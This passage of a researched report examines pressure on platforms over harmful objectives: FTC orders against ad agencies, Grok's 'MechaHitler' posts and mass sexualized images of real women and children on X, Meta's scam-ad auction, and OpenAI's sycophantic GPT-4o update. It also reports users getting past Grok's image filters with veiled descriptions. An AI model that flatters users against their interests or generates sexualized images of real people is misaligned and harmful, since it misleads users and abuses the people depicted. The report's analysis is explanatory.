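NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate the reliability of news outlets, says the orders are destroying the market for its ratings among advertising agencies. Its dispute with the FTC began earlier, in November 2024, when Andrew Ferguson, who became the commission's chairman two months later, wrote that NewsGuard had "led collusive ad-boycotts", according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. In May 2025 the FTC demanded records going back to 2018, and NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages.

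NewsGuard sued the FTC in February 2026. Its *Complaint* (2026) accuses the agency of using a "supposed antitrust investigation" to punish a news organization for its opinions, in violation of the First Amendment. The company asked the court to strike down the demand for records and the condition on the Omnicom merger.

The FTC rejected NewsGuard's accusation of retaliation. Under the legal test it applied, NewsGuard had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the agency's action would deter an ordinary person from speaking again, and that the speech had caused the action. The FTC assumed that some of NewsGuard's work was protected but concluded that the company had shown neither deterrence nor causation.

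In April the FTC withdrew its demand for records, saying its settlements with WPP, Publicis and Dentsu had made them unnecessary. It said the new restrictions were "materially identical" to Omnicom's. NewsGuard replied that the settlements made its position worse, because more of its potential customers now faced the same restrictions. Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to block the FTC while the case continued. According to a lawyer for NewsGuard, she found that the company had not shown irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later victory could not repair. She did not rule out a new request.

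NewsGuard appealed, and the federal appeals court in Washington heard the case on October 6. MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026) quotes NewsGuard's lawyer: "the First Amendment restrains governmental actors and protects private ones". The judges asked how the FTC had harmed the company, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. The latest ruling is Friedrich's refusal, which leaves open whether the restrictions are constitutional.

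The harm to NewsGuard is hard to establish because advertisers can still tell their agencies to use its ratings. NewsGuard loses little if many of them do, but it could lose most of its business from them if they used the ratings mainly because agencies had built them into their standard lists.

Media Matters, the watchdog that published screenshots of ads beside pro-Nazi posts on X, has had more success. In August 2025, a judge blocked an FTC investigation into its possible role in advertiser boycotts, finding that the investigation probably violated the First Amendment. Two of three appeals judges left the block in place that October, according to MediaPost's *Court Preserves Block On FTC Probe Of Media Matters*.

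### Competition, speech and the buyer's choice

The case for the orders starts with competition among agencies for clients. One agency might offer a cautious list of news sites, and another a longer, cheaper one. If the agencies agree on a common standard, clients lose that choice, and a publisher that fails the standard loses most of its potential buyers at once. A publisher with an unpopular political outlook may then have to change what it publishes or close. Ferguson and the House committee saw this as private censorship of conservatives.

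Smith and colleagues found that verification vendors disagree with one another, which gives this argument some support. When buyers use different lists, a publisher that one buyer misjudges can still sell to the others. If all buyers adopt the same list, its mistakes affect every buyer, and clients who have never seen the list will not know to complain.

But that argument applies mainly to agreements between agencies, and the WPP order also restricts lists that one agency makes for itself. Antitrust law normally doesn't restrict such decisions. A settlement can go further than the law to keep a company from restoring an illegal agreement by other means, but this one goes much further. It treats rejecting a site for a low accuracy rating as suspect, while allowing an agency to reject the same site for slow pages or poor sales.

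Critics argue that advertisers have no duty to pay for speech they dislike, and that asking an expert which sites are reliable is part of choosing where to advertise. Techdirt's *Oh Look, The MAGA FTC Built The Censorship Industrial Complex* (2026) accuses the FTC of doing what it claimed to oppose, since it was now deciding whose opinions about the news the biggest ad agencies could use. The grounds the FTC chose strengthen this criticism, because an agency worried only about collusion could have banned all joint lists, political or not.

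The critics have a stronger case about the choices each agency made alone than about those the agencies made jointly. The Supreme Court has ruled both ways on boycotts that mix politics and commerce. In 1982 it held that the First Amendment protected Black residents of a Mississippi county who had boycotted white merchants to demand equal treatment. In 1990 it ruled against lawyers in Washington because they stood to profit from their boycott, a joint refusal to represent poor defendants until the city raised the lawyers' fees.

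Advertisers fall between the lawyers and the Mississippi residents. A group that demands safer placements is closer to the lawyers, because it wants a better product for its money. A group that demands a less harmful ranking system, mainly for the sake of users, looks more like the Mississippi residents, although a court might not extend the same protection to large companies that bid against one another for ad space. The demand for a less harmful ranking system, which advertisers have rarely made, may therefore be easier to defend than their usual demand for safer placements.

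These restrictions have reduced advertisers' leverage over ranking less than one might expect from the size of the legal fight. GARM's categories did not cover ranking, so closing the alliance mainly removed a tool for changing where ads appeared. It also removed a place where advertisers could have agreed to ask for more than changes in ad placement.

### What advertisers may still do

| Form of pressure | Legal position in the United States, late 2026 |
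|---|---|
| One company stops advertising, for any reason | Generally lawful |
| One company tells its agency which sites to avoid, including for their politics | Lawful, and the WPP order expressly permits it |
| Several companies leave at about the same time without agreeing to | Lawful, but they may have to prove it in court |
| Campaigners publish research or urge companies to leave | Generally protected speech |
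| Advertisers agree to leave together | Unsettled while the Fifth Circuit considers X's appeal |
| An agency applies its own list based on viewpoints to all its clients | Barred for agencies under the FTC's orders |
| Rival agencies agree to restrict business with a publisher over its news or commentary | Barred for agencies under the FTC's orders |

A campaign like Stop Hate for Profit would now be harder to run. Its organizers could still ask companies to stop advertising on a platform, and each company could still decide to do so. But companies announced publicly that they were joining in 2020, and a platform's lawyers could present such announcements as evidence of an agreement. A cautious company would leave without mentioning the campaign, which would make it harder for others to follow and for the platform to know what would bring the company back.

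An advertiser that acts alone faces less antitrust risk than one that joins a boycott, and it can stay away longer. Procter & Gamble and AT&T both stayed off YouTube long after most other advertisers had returned. Either could have made its return depend on a change to the recommendation system instead of on safer ad placements. A company could do the same today if it spent enough for its absence to hurt the platform's revenue, but it could not ask its competitors to promise to stay away too.

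## Grok's sexualized images on X in 2025 and 2026

In January 2026, xAI's chatbot, Grok, was posting sexualized pictures of real women and children on X at users' request. This gave advertisers an obvious reason to leave X, and any advertiser acting alone could have done so with little legal risk. Grok made the pictures itself, whereas the AI systems on YouTube and Facebook had spread harmful material made by people. xAI also owned X, which sold ads.

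### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

Six months earlier, on July 8, 2025, Grok's X account, which answers users' questions, posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI paused the account that evening. The company said an update the night before had mistakenly restored old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

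A system prompt is the set of written instructions that a chatbot receives along with each user's message. xAI tested Grok's old system prompt piece by piece to find the instructions responsible, and blamed three in a statement that the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced. The first told Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". The second told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". According to xAI, these lines sometimes made Grok set aside its core values to produce an engaging reply, and made it reinforce hate speech already in a thread.

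The instructions pointed Grok toward the same goal as engagement ranking, with a similar result. They weren't strictly an optimization objective, because an instruction can work without anyone measuring how engaging the replies are. xAI deleted the instructions and published the new prompt, which is closer to changing an objective than most platform responses to boycotts have been.

Advertisers had no visible part in stopping Grok's praise of Hitler. Three days after the posts, *X advertisers remain silent after Grok goes off the rails* (Collier, 2025) reported that most major advertisers were saying nothing about their plans. By then xAI had paused the account. xAI also had little to lose by fixing the chatbot, since the praise embarrassed the company and few users would miss it, whereas the image tool was much more popular.

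### How the images spread

On December 24, 2025, Musk announced that X users could now edit images on the site with Grok. They didn't need the poster's permission. *Live Coverage* (Dupré, 2026), a timeline of the episode, dates the surge in requests to undress women and girls to December 28 to 31. Users would ask Grok to put the woman in a photo in a bikini, and Grok's account would post the result publicly. The targets included Sweden's deputy prime minister and many women with no public role.

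Interest in Grok's images surged on December 31, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, The New York Times). Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from that day through January 8, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine days.

On January 6, X's head of product said that engagement over the previous four days had been the highest in the platform's history. He did not mention the images, and other news that week may explain much of the record. Still, a manager watching only engagement would have had no reason to turn the tool off.

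### Two estimates of the number

Conger and colleagues used two AI models to examine 525,000 of the images, all posted from January 1 to 7. One model found the images that contained women, and the other classified those as sexual or not. People then checked a selection. The reporters estimated that at least 41% of the images were sexualized, or at least 1.8 million over the nine days.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk had sued in 2023 over its research on X, took a random sample of 20,000 images from December 29 to January 8. With the help of AI, it classified 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualized. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the group used this sample to estimate that about 3 million of 4.6 million images were sexualized. The sample included 101 sexualized images of what appeared to be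 children, which scales up to about 23,000.

The center's total is higher partly because it included men and children, covered two more days, and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualized. Sampling error is small for the total, which is based on 12,995 images. The estimate for children is based on only 101, so sampling error alone gives it a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes about age would widen that range.

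The center also did not examine the original photos or the requests, or determine whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some of the 3 million images may therefore show consenting adults or people who don't exist. Both estimates leave out whatever people made privately in Grok's separate app and on its website.

A third count is closer to the lower estimate. The researcher Genevieve Oh found about 6,700 sexualized images an hour over one day in early January, a rate that would produce 1.4 million in nine days.

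X was slow to remove sexualized images of children. On January 15, 29% of those in the center's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

### Advertisers stayed, or left quietly

*These companies advertised on X as Grok produced sexualized images of kids*, an article in the newsletter Popular Information, lists 37 large companies whose ads were running on X on January 12, when the scandal had been in the news for more than a week. They include Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Chipotle and the NFL. The newsletter asked each company whether it was concerned about paying for ads there, and all 37 declined to comment or did not reply.

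Some of the same companies had reacted very differently before. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among more than 100 companies that stopped advertising on X in late 2023 after Musk endorsed an antisemitic post. Chipotle had paused its ads in 2022 just to see where Musk, the new owner, was taking the platform.

The list includes only companies that were still advertising, so it can't show how many others had left, or whether the 37 had cut their budgets. Popular Information named no brand that left over the images. Thred reported that British advertisers were quietly dropping X, but that is weak evidence. Departures over the images may explain part of the fall in X's ad revenue that quarter, but companies that left quietly put little public pressure on X.

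The Media Leader's *Inside the Grok CSAM scandal* (2026) offers reasons for advertisers' silence. Ruben Schreurs, who runs the advertising auditor Ebiquity, told the trade publication that a company that left publicly risked being "in the crosshairs of Musk and his circle". The article also cites X's lawsuit against advertisers and the FTC's condition on the Omnicom merger. Schreurs still advised companies to avoid any platform without sufficient moderation.

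The director general of ISBA, which represents British advertisers, called the images extremely concerning and welcomed contact with X by Ofcom, the British communications regulator. He said that advertisers needed transparency to make "their individual decisions" about spending. He may have said "individual" to avoid the kind of lawsuit X had brought. ISBA publicly backed the regulator but did not call for a boycott.

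X later tried to reassure advertisers by changing how it placed ads. Business Insider's *Leaked deck shows Elon Musk's X is promoting Grok's brand-safety scores* describes a February 2026 sales presentation in which X promised brand-safety scores of nearly 100%, as measured by IAS and DoubleVerify. Advertisers could keep their ads away from up to 4,000 keywords and 2,000 accounts, and Grok would check posts and profiles for suitability. X could do all of this without restricting the images Grok made.

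### What came before each restriction

X responded to the images in three steps during January. The table lists each step with the official actions that, according to Dupré and Popular Information, came in the days before it.

| Date | Official action in the days before | What X or xAI did | What remained possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 3 | India demanded action within 72 hours; French prosecutors and Malaysia's regulator promised investigations | Threatened to suspend users who made illegal content | Everything |
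| January 8–9 | Ofcom contacted X urgently; the European Commission called the images illegal | Limited image requests to Grok's account to paying subscribers | Free editing through a button on X and in Grok's app and website |
| January 14 | Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok; Ofcom opened a formal investigation; California announced one the same day | Stopped Grok's account from editing real people into revealing clothing, for subscribers too | Sexualized images in the app and on the website |

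X first responded by blaming users and announcing no fixes (Ars Technica, *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced*, 2026). Its next two steps restricted Grok, and their timing suggests that governments were the main cause. Each came within days of new official action, whereas the 37 companies were still advertising on X two days before the stricter restriction.

Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, puts the national blocks before the limit to subscribers, but Dupré's dated entries put them two days after. If Dupré is right, the blocks could have influenced only the January 14 restriction. Lawsuits by victims explain the restrictions less well. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued on January 15, after both restrictions, although xAI may have anticipated such suits.

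The timing alone doesn't show whether X was responding to governments or to the public outrage driving them. The wording of the January 14 rule helps, because X said it would block everyone from generating such images with the version of Grok built into X "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". A company trying to please advertisers would have had little reason to limit the block to those jurisdictions, since advertisers would dislike the images even where they were legal.

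Governments could also threaten X with much larger losses. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reported that Ofcom could fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. If a country blocks X, the company loses all its users there and can no longer show them ads.

Apple and Google had similar power through their app stores. Three Democratic senators asked them to suspend X and Grok from the stores in the same week that xAI limited the tool to subscribers, so this pressure may have contributed too. Both companies were on the list of 37 and could withdraw their own advertising, but removing X from their stores would have cut it off from most new phone users.

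Both restrictions changed content rules but left gaps. Conger and colleagues found that Grok now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. In February, Reuters found that Grok would make sexualized images even when users warned it that the person had not consented. Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) reports that NBC News found new sexualized images in public in April. By June, users were getting around the filters with veiled descriptions, according to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026), which summarizes a Wired investigation.

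### Charging for the tool

The limit to subscribers greatly reduced the number of images, but it also changed how X profited from them. Until January 8, X could profit only indirectly, through the attention the images brought to its ads. Afterward, anyone who wanted Grok's account to undress a stranger had to buy a subscription first, so X would lose some of that money if it refused the request. Critics called the change insulting and ineffective the day after it began, Nolan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*. Virginia later argued in a lawsuit that the change had not stopped the images and "simply made that generation profitable", as Rankin reported.

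In X's defense, subscribers provide payment details, which makes abusers easier to identify and may deter some people. The arrangement also lasted only about six days before X applied the bikini rule to subscribers too, so X probably earned little from it.

But the episode shows that paying customers and advertisers can put opposing pressures on a company. Brands gain nothing from sexualized pictures and may suffer from appearing near them, while some subscribers were paying for those pictures. The women pictured could not apply meaningful pressure by taking their business elsewhere. Many were not Grok customers, and the harm to them was an externality.

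### SpaceX's disclosures

SpaceX had to describe these risks when it prepared to go public. In its *S-1/A*, an amended prospectus from June 2026, the company warned that features such as Grok's "Spicy" image mode could lead to investigations, lawsuits, a backlash from users or advertisers, and limits on where it could sell its products. It added that regulators might force it to restrict or discontinue the less constrained modes, and that app stores might remove its apps.

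SpaceX mentioned an advertiser backlash over these modes only as a possibility, whereas investigations and class actions were already under way. It also wrote that "loss of access to certain markets" had "occurred in the past", which may also cover Brazil's 2024 ban on X, which was unrelated to Grok. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, so the list doesn't reliably show how likely SpaceX thought each one was.

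In August 2026 SpaceX reported that it had set aside $354 million for litigation losses that were "probable and reasonably estimable", according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). That is about a fifth of what X earned from ads in 2025, but it covers every kind of case, including patent and privacy disputes. The total may include little for Grok, because a company doesn't have to set money aside for a loss it can't yet estimate.

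### The investigations and lawsuits in late 2026

Almost a year after the images spread, the largest regulatory case, the European Commission's investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, is still undecided. The Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. In one of them, X classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". A separate EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in the first week of December.

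Ireland's data protection regulator opened an inquiry in February. Investigations in Britain, Canada, Brazil and California were still open in April, when Musk ignored a summons from French prosecutors. Canada's privacy commissioner has since reached a preliminary finding that xAI may have broken the law by not building in safeguards from the start. The commissioner also saw no evidence yet that the new safeguards worked.

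In the United States, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and the former xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, under consumer protection law on November 23. They allege that the companies left out standard safeguards to attract users and then misled the public about the fixes. Virginia wants $2,500 for each willful violation and any profits from those violations. Virginia also quotes Grok's published instructions to "assume good intent" and not to take words such as "teenage" as necessarily meaning that someone was underage. The company replied that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool.

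Victims are also suing. Three teenagers in Tennessee have brought one case, and in November *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported claims by several people who say Grok made naked images from their childhood photos. xAI has tried to place responsibility on users. In July it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly generating child sexual abuse material with Grok, its first such case against a user, according to *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026).

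## Scam advertising on Meta

Some of the harm on Facebook and Instagram comes from advertisers who buy ads for fake investments, fraudulent shops, illegal casinos and banned medical products. Meta's AI systems show these ads to the people most likely to respond. These advertisers would never join a boycott over scams, but honest advertisers had reasons to demand that Meta correct the problem, because scammers bid against them for ad space and imitate their brands.

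### How the auction chooses an ad

The highest bid doesn't always win Meta's ad auctions. As Meta explains to advertisers, its system gives each ad a score:

score = bid × predicted chance of a response + quality

The bid is what the advertiser will pay for a result, such as a click or a completed form. A machine-learning model predicts how likely this person is to produce that result. Quality is an adjustment based partly on how often people hide the ad. The score is the auction's optimization objective.

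In an invented example, a bank and a fake investment scheme compete to show an ad to the same person:

| Ad | Bid per result | Predicted chance | Quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | $20 | 0.1% | 0 | 2 cents |
| Fake investment, at first | $30 | 0.05% | −0.5 cents | 1 cent |
| Fake investment, after the person clicks on a similar ad | $30 | 0.1% | −0.5 cents | 2.5 cents |

The bank's ad wins the auction until the person clicks on a scam. The model then doubles its prediction for the fake investment ad, which starts winning instead. Nobody at Meta has to intend this. The model counts a click on a fraud the same as a click on a real offer, so it predicts that someone who has clicked on one scam is more likely to click on another. The quality adjustment could prevent this only if Meta recognized the ad as bad and deducted more than a cent.

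Meta's staff noted in internal documents that people who clicked on scam ads were likely to see more of them, because the company's system personalizes ads to a user's interests.

### What Reuters found

Reuters began reporting on those documents in November 2025. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* collects the prize-winning articles. In late 2024, Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion. The total includes ads for illegal gambling, sexual services and dubious health products. Ads with clear signs of fraud brought in about $7 billion a year, and users saw 15 billion of them a day.

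Scammers were paying Meta about an eighth of a cent each time someone saw one of their ads. They presumably took in more than they spent on the ads, which was $7 billion a year, so their victims were probably losing more than $7 billion a year.

Meta banned an advertiser only if its software estimated at least a 95% chance that the advertiser was committing fraud. If the estimates were accurate, 90 of every 100 advertisers rated at 90% would be fraudulent, and Meta would ban none of them. A 95% threshold makes sense if wrongly banning one honest business is as bad as letting 19 fraudulent ones continue. Meta gave big spenders more leeway. It blocked small advertisers only after they had been flagged for financial fraud at least eight times, while some "High Value Accounts" collected more than 500 strikes and stayed open.

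Meta made suspected scammers below the threshold pay more to win an auction, which it called a "penalty bid". If the penalty takes another cent off the fake investment's score in the example, a bid of $30 per result scores 1.5 cents and loses to the bank, but a bid of $40 still wins. If winners pay the lowest amount that would have won, the penalty raises the price of that view from 2.5 cents to 3.5. Scammers who take the most from each victim can best afford it.

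Still, penalty bids changed how the auction chose ads, so they count as a partial change to its objective. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that the bids had reduced scam reports in tests and had also slightly reduced ad revenue.

In the first half of 2025, Meta also barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking actions that would cost more than 0.15% of total revenue, about $135 million. If prohibited ads still brought in 10.1% of revenue, and Meta lost everything a removed ad had earned, the limit would have let the team remove only 1.5% of them, measured by revenue. In practice the team could remove more, because another bidder takes the space and offsets some of the loss. But the limit also counted honest ads that the team blocked by mistake.

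Meta's experience with Chinese advertisers suggests that it could have done more to stop scam ads. Facebook is blocked to users in China, but Chinese companies spent $18.4 billion in 2024 on Meta ads aimed at people elsewhere, and about 19% of that paid for scams and other banned content. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. Staff then wrote that the team had to pause its work because of an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg). Meta disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always temporary, and that Zuckerberg had not ordered Meta to disband it but had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

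### Meta's reply

Stone said that the documents gave "a selective view" and that the 10.1% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said Meta had since found that the true share was lower, but he declined to give it. He also said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

Stone said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025. The removals are hard to interpret without knowing how many scam ads got through, and they can't be compared with the 15 billion a day, which counts every time someone saw an ad. The drop in reports is better evidence, though people may report less if they expect nothing to happen. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about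 scam messages.

### The price of a fine

Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion for scam ads. According to a document from November 2024, it earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads with "higher legal risk", such as those impersonating a brand or a public figure. At that rate, it would earn back a $1 billion fine in 52 days. Meta staff concluded in the document that this revenue almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement. They also wrote that Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulation was imminent. Meta spokesman Andy Stone denied that this was company policy.

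The comparison overstates what Meta would lose by removing the ads, because Meta could sell the space to other bidders. If they paid 90% as much, giving up $7 billion of scam ads would cost $700 million a year, less than a $1 billion fine. If they paid half as much, it would cost $3.5 billion. The break-even point is about 86%, assuming Meta would otherwise pay the full fine every year and would avoid it completely by removing the ads. A single fine that Meta might never have to pay would give it much less incentive to remove them.

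Meta's staff estimated that checking the identity of every advertiser would cost about $2 billion to implement and could lower the company's revenue by up to 4.8%, or $7.9 billion at the 2024 level. They also thought it would reduce scams, and that Meta could introduce it in any country in less than six weeks.

### Why honest advertisers did not force a change

Advertisers had some influence. In 2022 Meta treated scam ads as a "low severity" problem and told staff to concentrate on scammers who impersonated celebrities and major brands, partly because those scams might upset advertisers. But by early 2023 Meta had laid off everyone on the team that handled advertisers' complaints about misuse of their brands.

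A worried brand could also buy protection from Meta, which sells businesses a verified badge, with better support and safeguards against impersonation, for as much as $349.99 a month. Managers feared that verifying everyone would reduce this income. Brands could settle for the badge, as they could for safer placements on YouTube, while scams that didn't impersonate a brand continued.

Scammers also cost honest advertisers money by bidding up the price of ad space. This cost is harder to see, because the bank in the example never learns who outbid it. Verification vendors wouldn't tell the bank either, since they check the content around its ads, not who else is bidding. If the scammers left, prices would fall a little for everyone, so a company that campaigned against them would get only a tiny share of the benefit.

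No single advertiser had much leverage over Meta. Its three largest advertisers in mid-2024 were the online retailers Shein, Temu and Amazon, which together spent about $21.8 million a day, or $8 billion a year. If all three had left and nobody had taken their space, Meta would have lost half as much as it expected to earn from scams and banned goods. More than half the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of Meta's 200 largest advertisers, broke the rules on deceptive practices. Meta charged the company higher prices before eventually cutting ties with it.

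Reuters reported no advertiser boycott over the scam ads, but consumer groups raised the matter with regulators. Consumer Reports wrote to American regulators within days of the first Reuters article, in its *Letter to FTC and state AGs re FB scams* (2025). The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) gave evidence to the European Commission, according to its *Meta fails to effectively tackle scams as EU Commission confirms consumer concerns*.

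### Verification in Taiwan

Taiwan changed Meta's behavior by threatening to fine it for each unverified scam ad. After Meta was slow to comply with a 2023 law on financial ads, regulators required it to verify all advertisers and set the fine at $180,000 per ad. At an eighth of a cent per view, one fine would equal the revenue from about 140 million views. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's profit in Taiwan, and it rushed to verify advertisers before the deadlines.

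Taiwan's digital ministry reported that investment scam ads fell by 96% and scam ads impersonating people fell by 94%. Meta's own tests in Taiwan and Singapore found that verification immediately cut scam ads by as much as 29%. The ministry's figures cover particular kinds of scam over a longer period, and Taiwan was also scanning ads with its own AI system.

But Taiwan's law did not make fraud less valuable in Meta's ad auction, and Meta's system still directed ads to people likely to respond. When it could no longer show a scammer's ad in Taiwan, it showed the ad more often in the other countries the scammer had chosen. Staff wrote that the revenue was "redistributed/rerouted" to those countries, and that the harm would move there too.

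Elsewhere Meta tried to avoid such laws. Reuters found that in Japan, Meta's staff learned which words regulators used to search its public library of ads, ran the same searches and deleted the scams they found. This removed real scams, as Stone pointed out, but it also made the regulators' searches a poor measure of how common scams were on the rest of the platform. Japan did not require verification, and Meta adopted the tactic in other countries.

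### Who pays the victims

Other governments have addressed who bears the loss from scams. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most customers whom fraudsters trick into sending money, up to £85,000 per claim. The sender's and recipient's banks split the cost, and the platform that sold the ad pays nothing. In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed on rules that would let banks recover such refunds from a platform that knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it.

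Liability for users' scam losses grows with those losses, so a platform can't treat it as a fixed cost of doing business. Meta estimated that European and British rules imposing this liability could cost it as much as $9.3 billion, more than it earned in a year from ads with clear signs of fraud. The EU version is narrower, because a platform that removes an ad once someone reports it may owe nothing to people who had already clicked on it.

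Victims and governments in the United States have mostly gone to court. The attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, citing the Reuters articles. Three users who say they lost money to cryptocurrency schemes sued Meta in September 2026, according to MediaPost's *Meta Sued Over Crypto Scams* (2026).

### Late 2026

Meta planned to reduce the share of its revenue from scams and banned goods to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. If total revenue grew by about 20% a year from 2024, 5.8% in 2027 would be roughly as many dollars as 10.1% was in 2024. Meta has also verified more of its customers. Verified customers, by Meta's own definition, supplied 55% of its revenue in 2024 and 70% by late 2025. In October 2026, Meta joined Google, Microsoft and others in a police operation against criminal networks (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta assists with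 scam crackdown in West Africa*).

Americans reported losing $2.1 billion in 2025 to scams that began on social media, and more of them on Facebook than on any other platform, according to FTC figures in Xcelcor's *What did the EU find about scam ads on Facebook and Instagram?* (2026).

On December 3, 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta had not properly assessed the risk of scam ads, had failed to catch fake accounts that posted them in bulk, and had given users poor tools for reporting them. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover, or $9.9 billion based on Meta's 2024 revenue. If Meta thought it had a one-in-ten chance of paying that much, the expected cost would be about $1 billion. Meta "firmly"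 rejected the findings, as Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026) reported, and can still contest them.

The Commission suggested verifying advertisers, training reviewers and sharing warnings with banks, among other remedies. These would keep more scam ads out of the auction but would not change how the auction scores those that get in.

The FTC has come closer to addressing the ad system's objective. On September 24, 2026, it asked for public comment on updating its rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies. It is considering how to stop platforms from optimizing ads in ways that may help impersonators (*FTC Seeks Public Comment on Updating Impersonation Rule*, 2026). Law360's *FTC Eyes Tech Cos.' Profits In Fight Against Online Scam Ads* quotes the agency's complaint that technology companies "internalize the revenue but externalize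 the risk". A rule on optimization could require Meta to stop using a person's clicks on suspected scams to choose that person's next ad. The FTC has not yet proposed wording, and it may decide against a new rule.

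## Paying users and advertisers of AI assistants

Advertisers have the leverage over social platforms, even though users are the ones harmed. Facebook's users, for example, don't pay Meta, so those hurt by scam ads have no payment to withhold. Subscribers to an AI assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude can stop paying, and they are often the people harmed when it goes wrong. Customers of AI assistants should therefore be in a better position to correct a harmful objective.

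Customers have complained in particular about *sycophancy* and *reward hacking*. Sycophancy is a tendency to tell people what they want to hear, such as praising a bad plan or agreeing with a false belief. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Customers who pay for working code have good reason to object to reward hacking, but many people enjoy sycophancy.

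### The flattering update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A week later, the company explained the cause in unusual detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models partly by *reinforcement learning*. It gives the model a prompt, scores its responses, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score combines several signals, including whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weights on these signals serve the same function as the weights on likes and replies in a feed.

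The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company has not published the weights, but invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose someone asks about a poor business plan, and the model could write either of two answers:

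| Answer | Main signal | User ratings | Score if ratings count for 10% | Score if ratings count for 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

Training favors the honest answer as long as ratings count for less than 20% of the score. Above that, it favors flattery, although the honest answer still scores higher on the main signal.

OpenAI's tests before the release did not stop the update. Automated evaluations looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, which compares users' reactions to the new and old versions, and the users who tried the new one seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The company gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' doubts.

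OpenAI then watched early usage and feedback for two days, while people posted examples of ChatGPT's absurd praise online. By Sunday, April 27, the company had decided the behavior was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback undid a change of objective, because OpenAI had trained the earlier version without the new signal. It took less than a week and required no organized boycott. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to block a launch over a model's behavior even when user tests looked good. Its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, included a plan to refine its training and system prompts.

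Users helped cause the problem by rating flattering replies highly, then helped expose it by complaining publicly, which made the flattery embarrassing. Someone may enjoy a compliment when rating a single reply, but find compliments ridiculous after a few days or after seeing ChatGPT give a stranger's terrible idea the same praise. OpenAI could count the ratings automatically, but someone had to read and interpret the complaints.

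### Subscribers ask for GPT-4o back

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes how complaints filled the ChatGPT forum on Reddit almost immediately. Some people had lost a model their work depended on, and others missed its personality.

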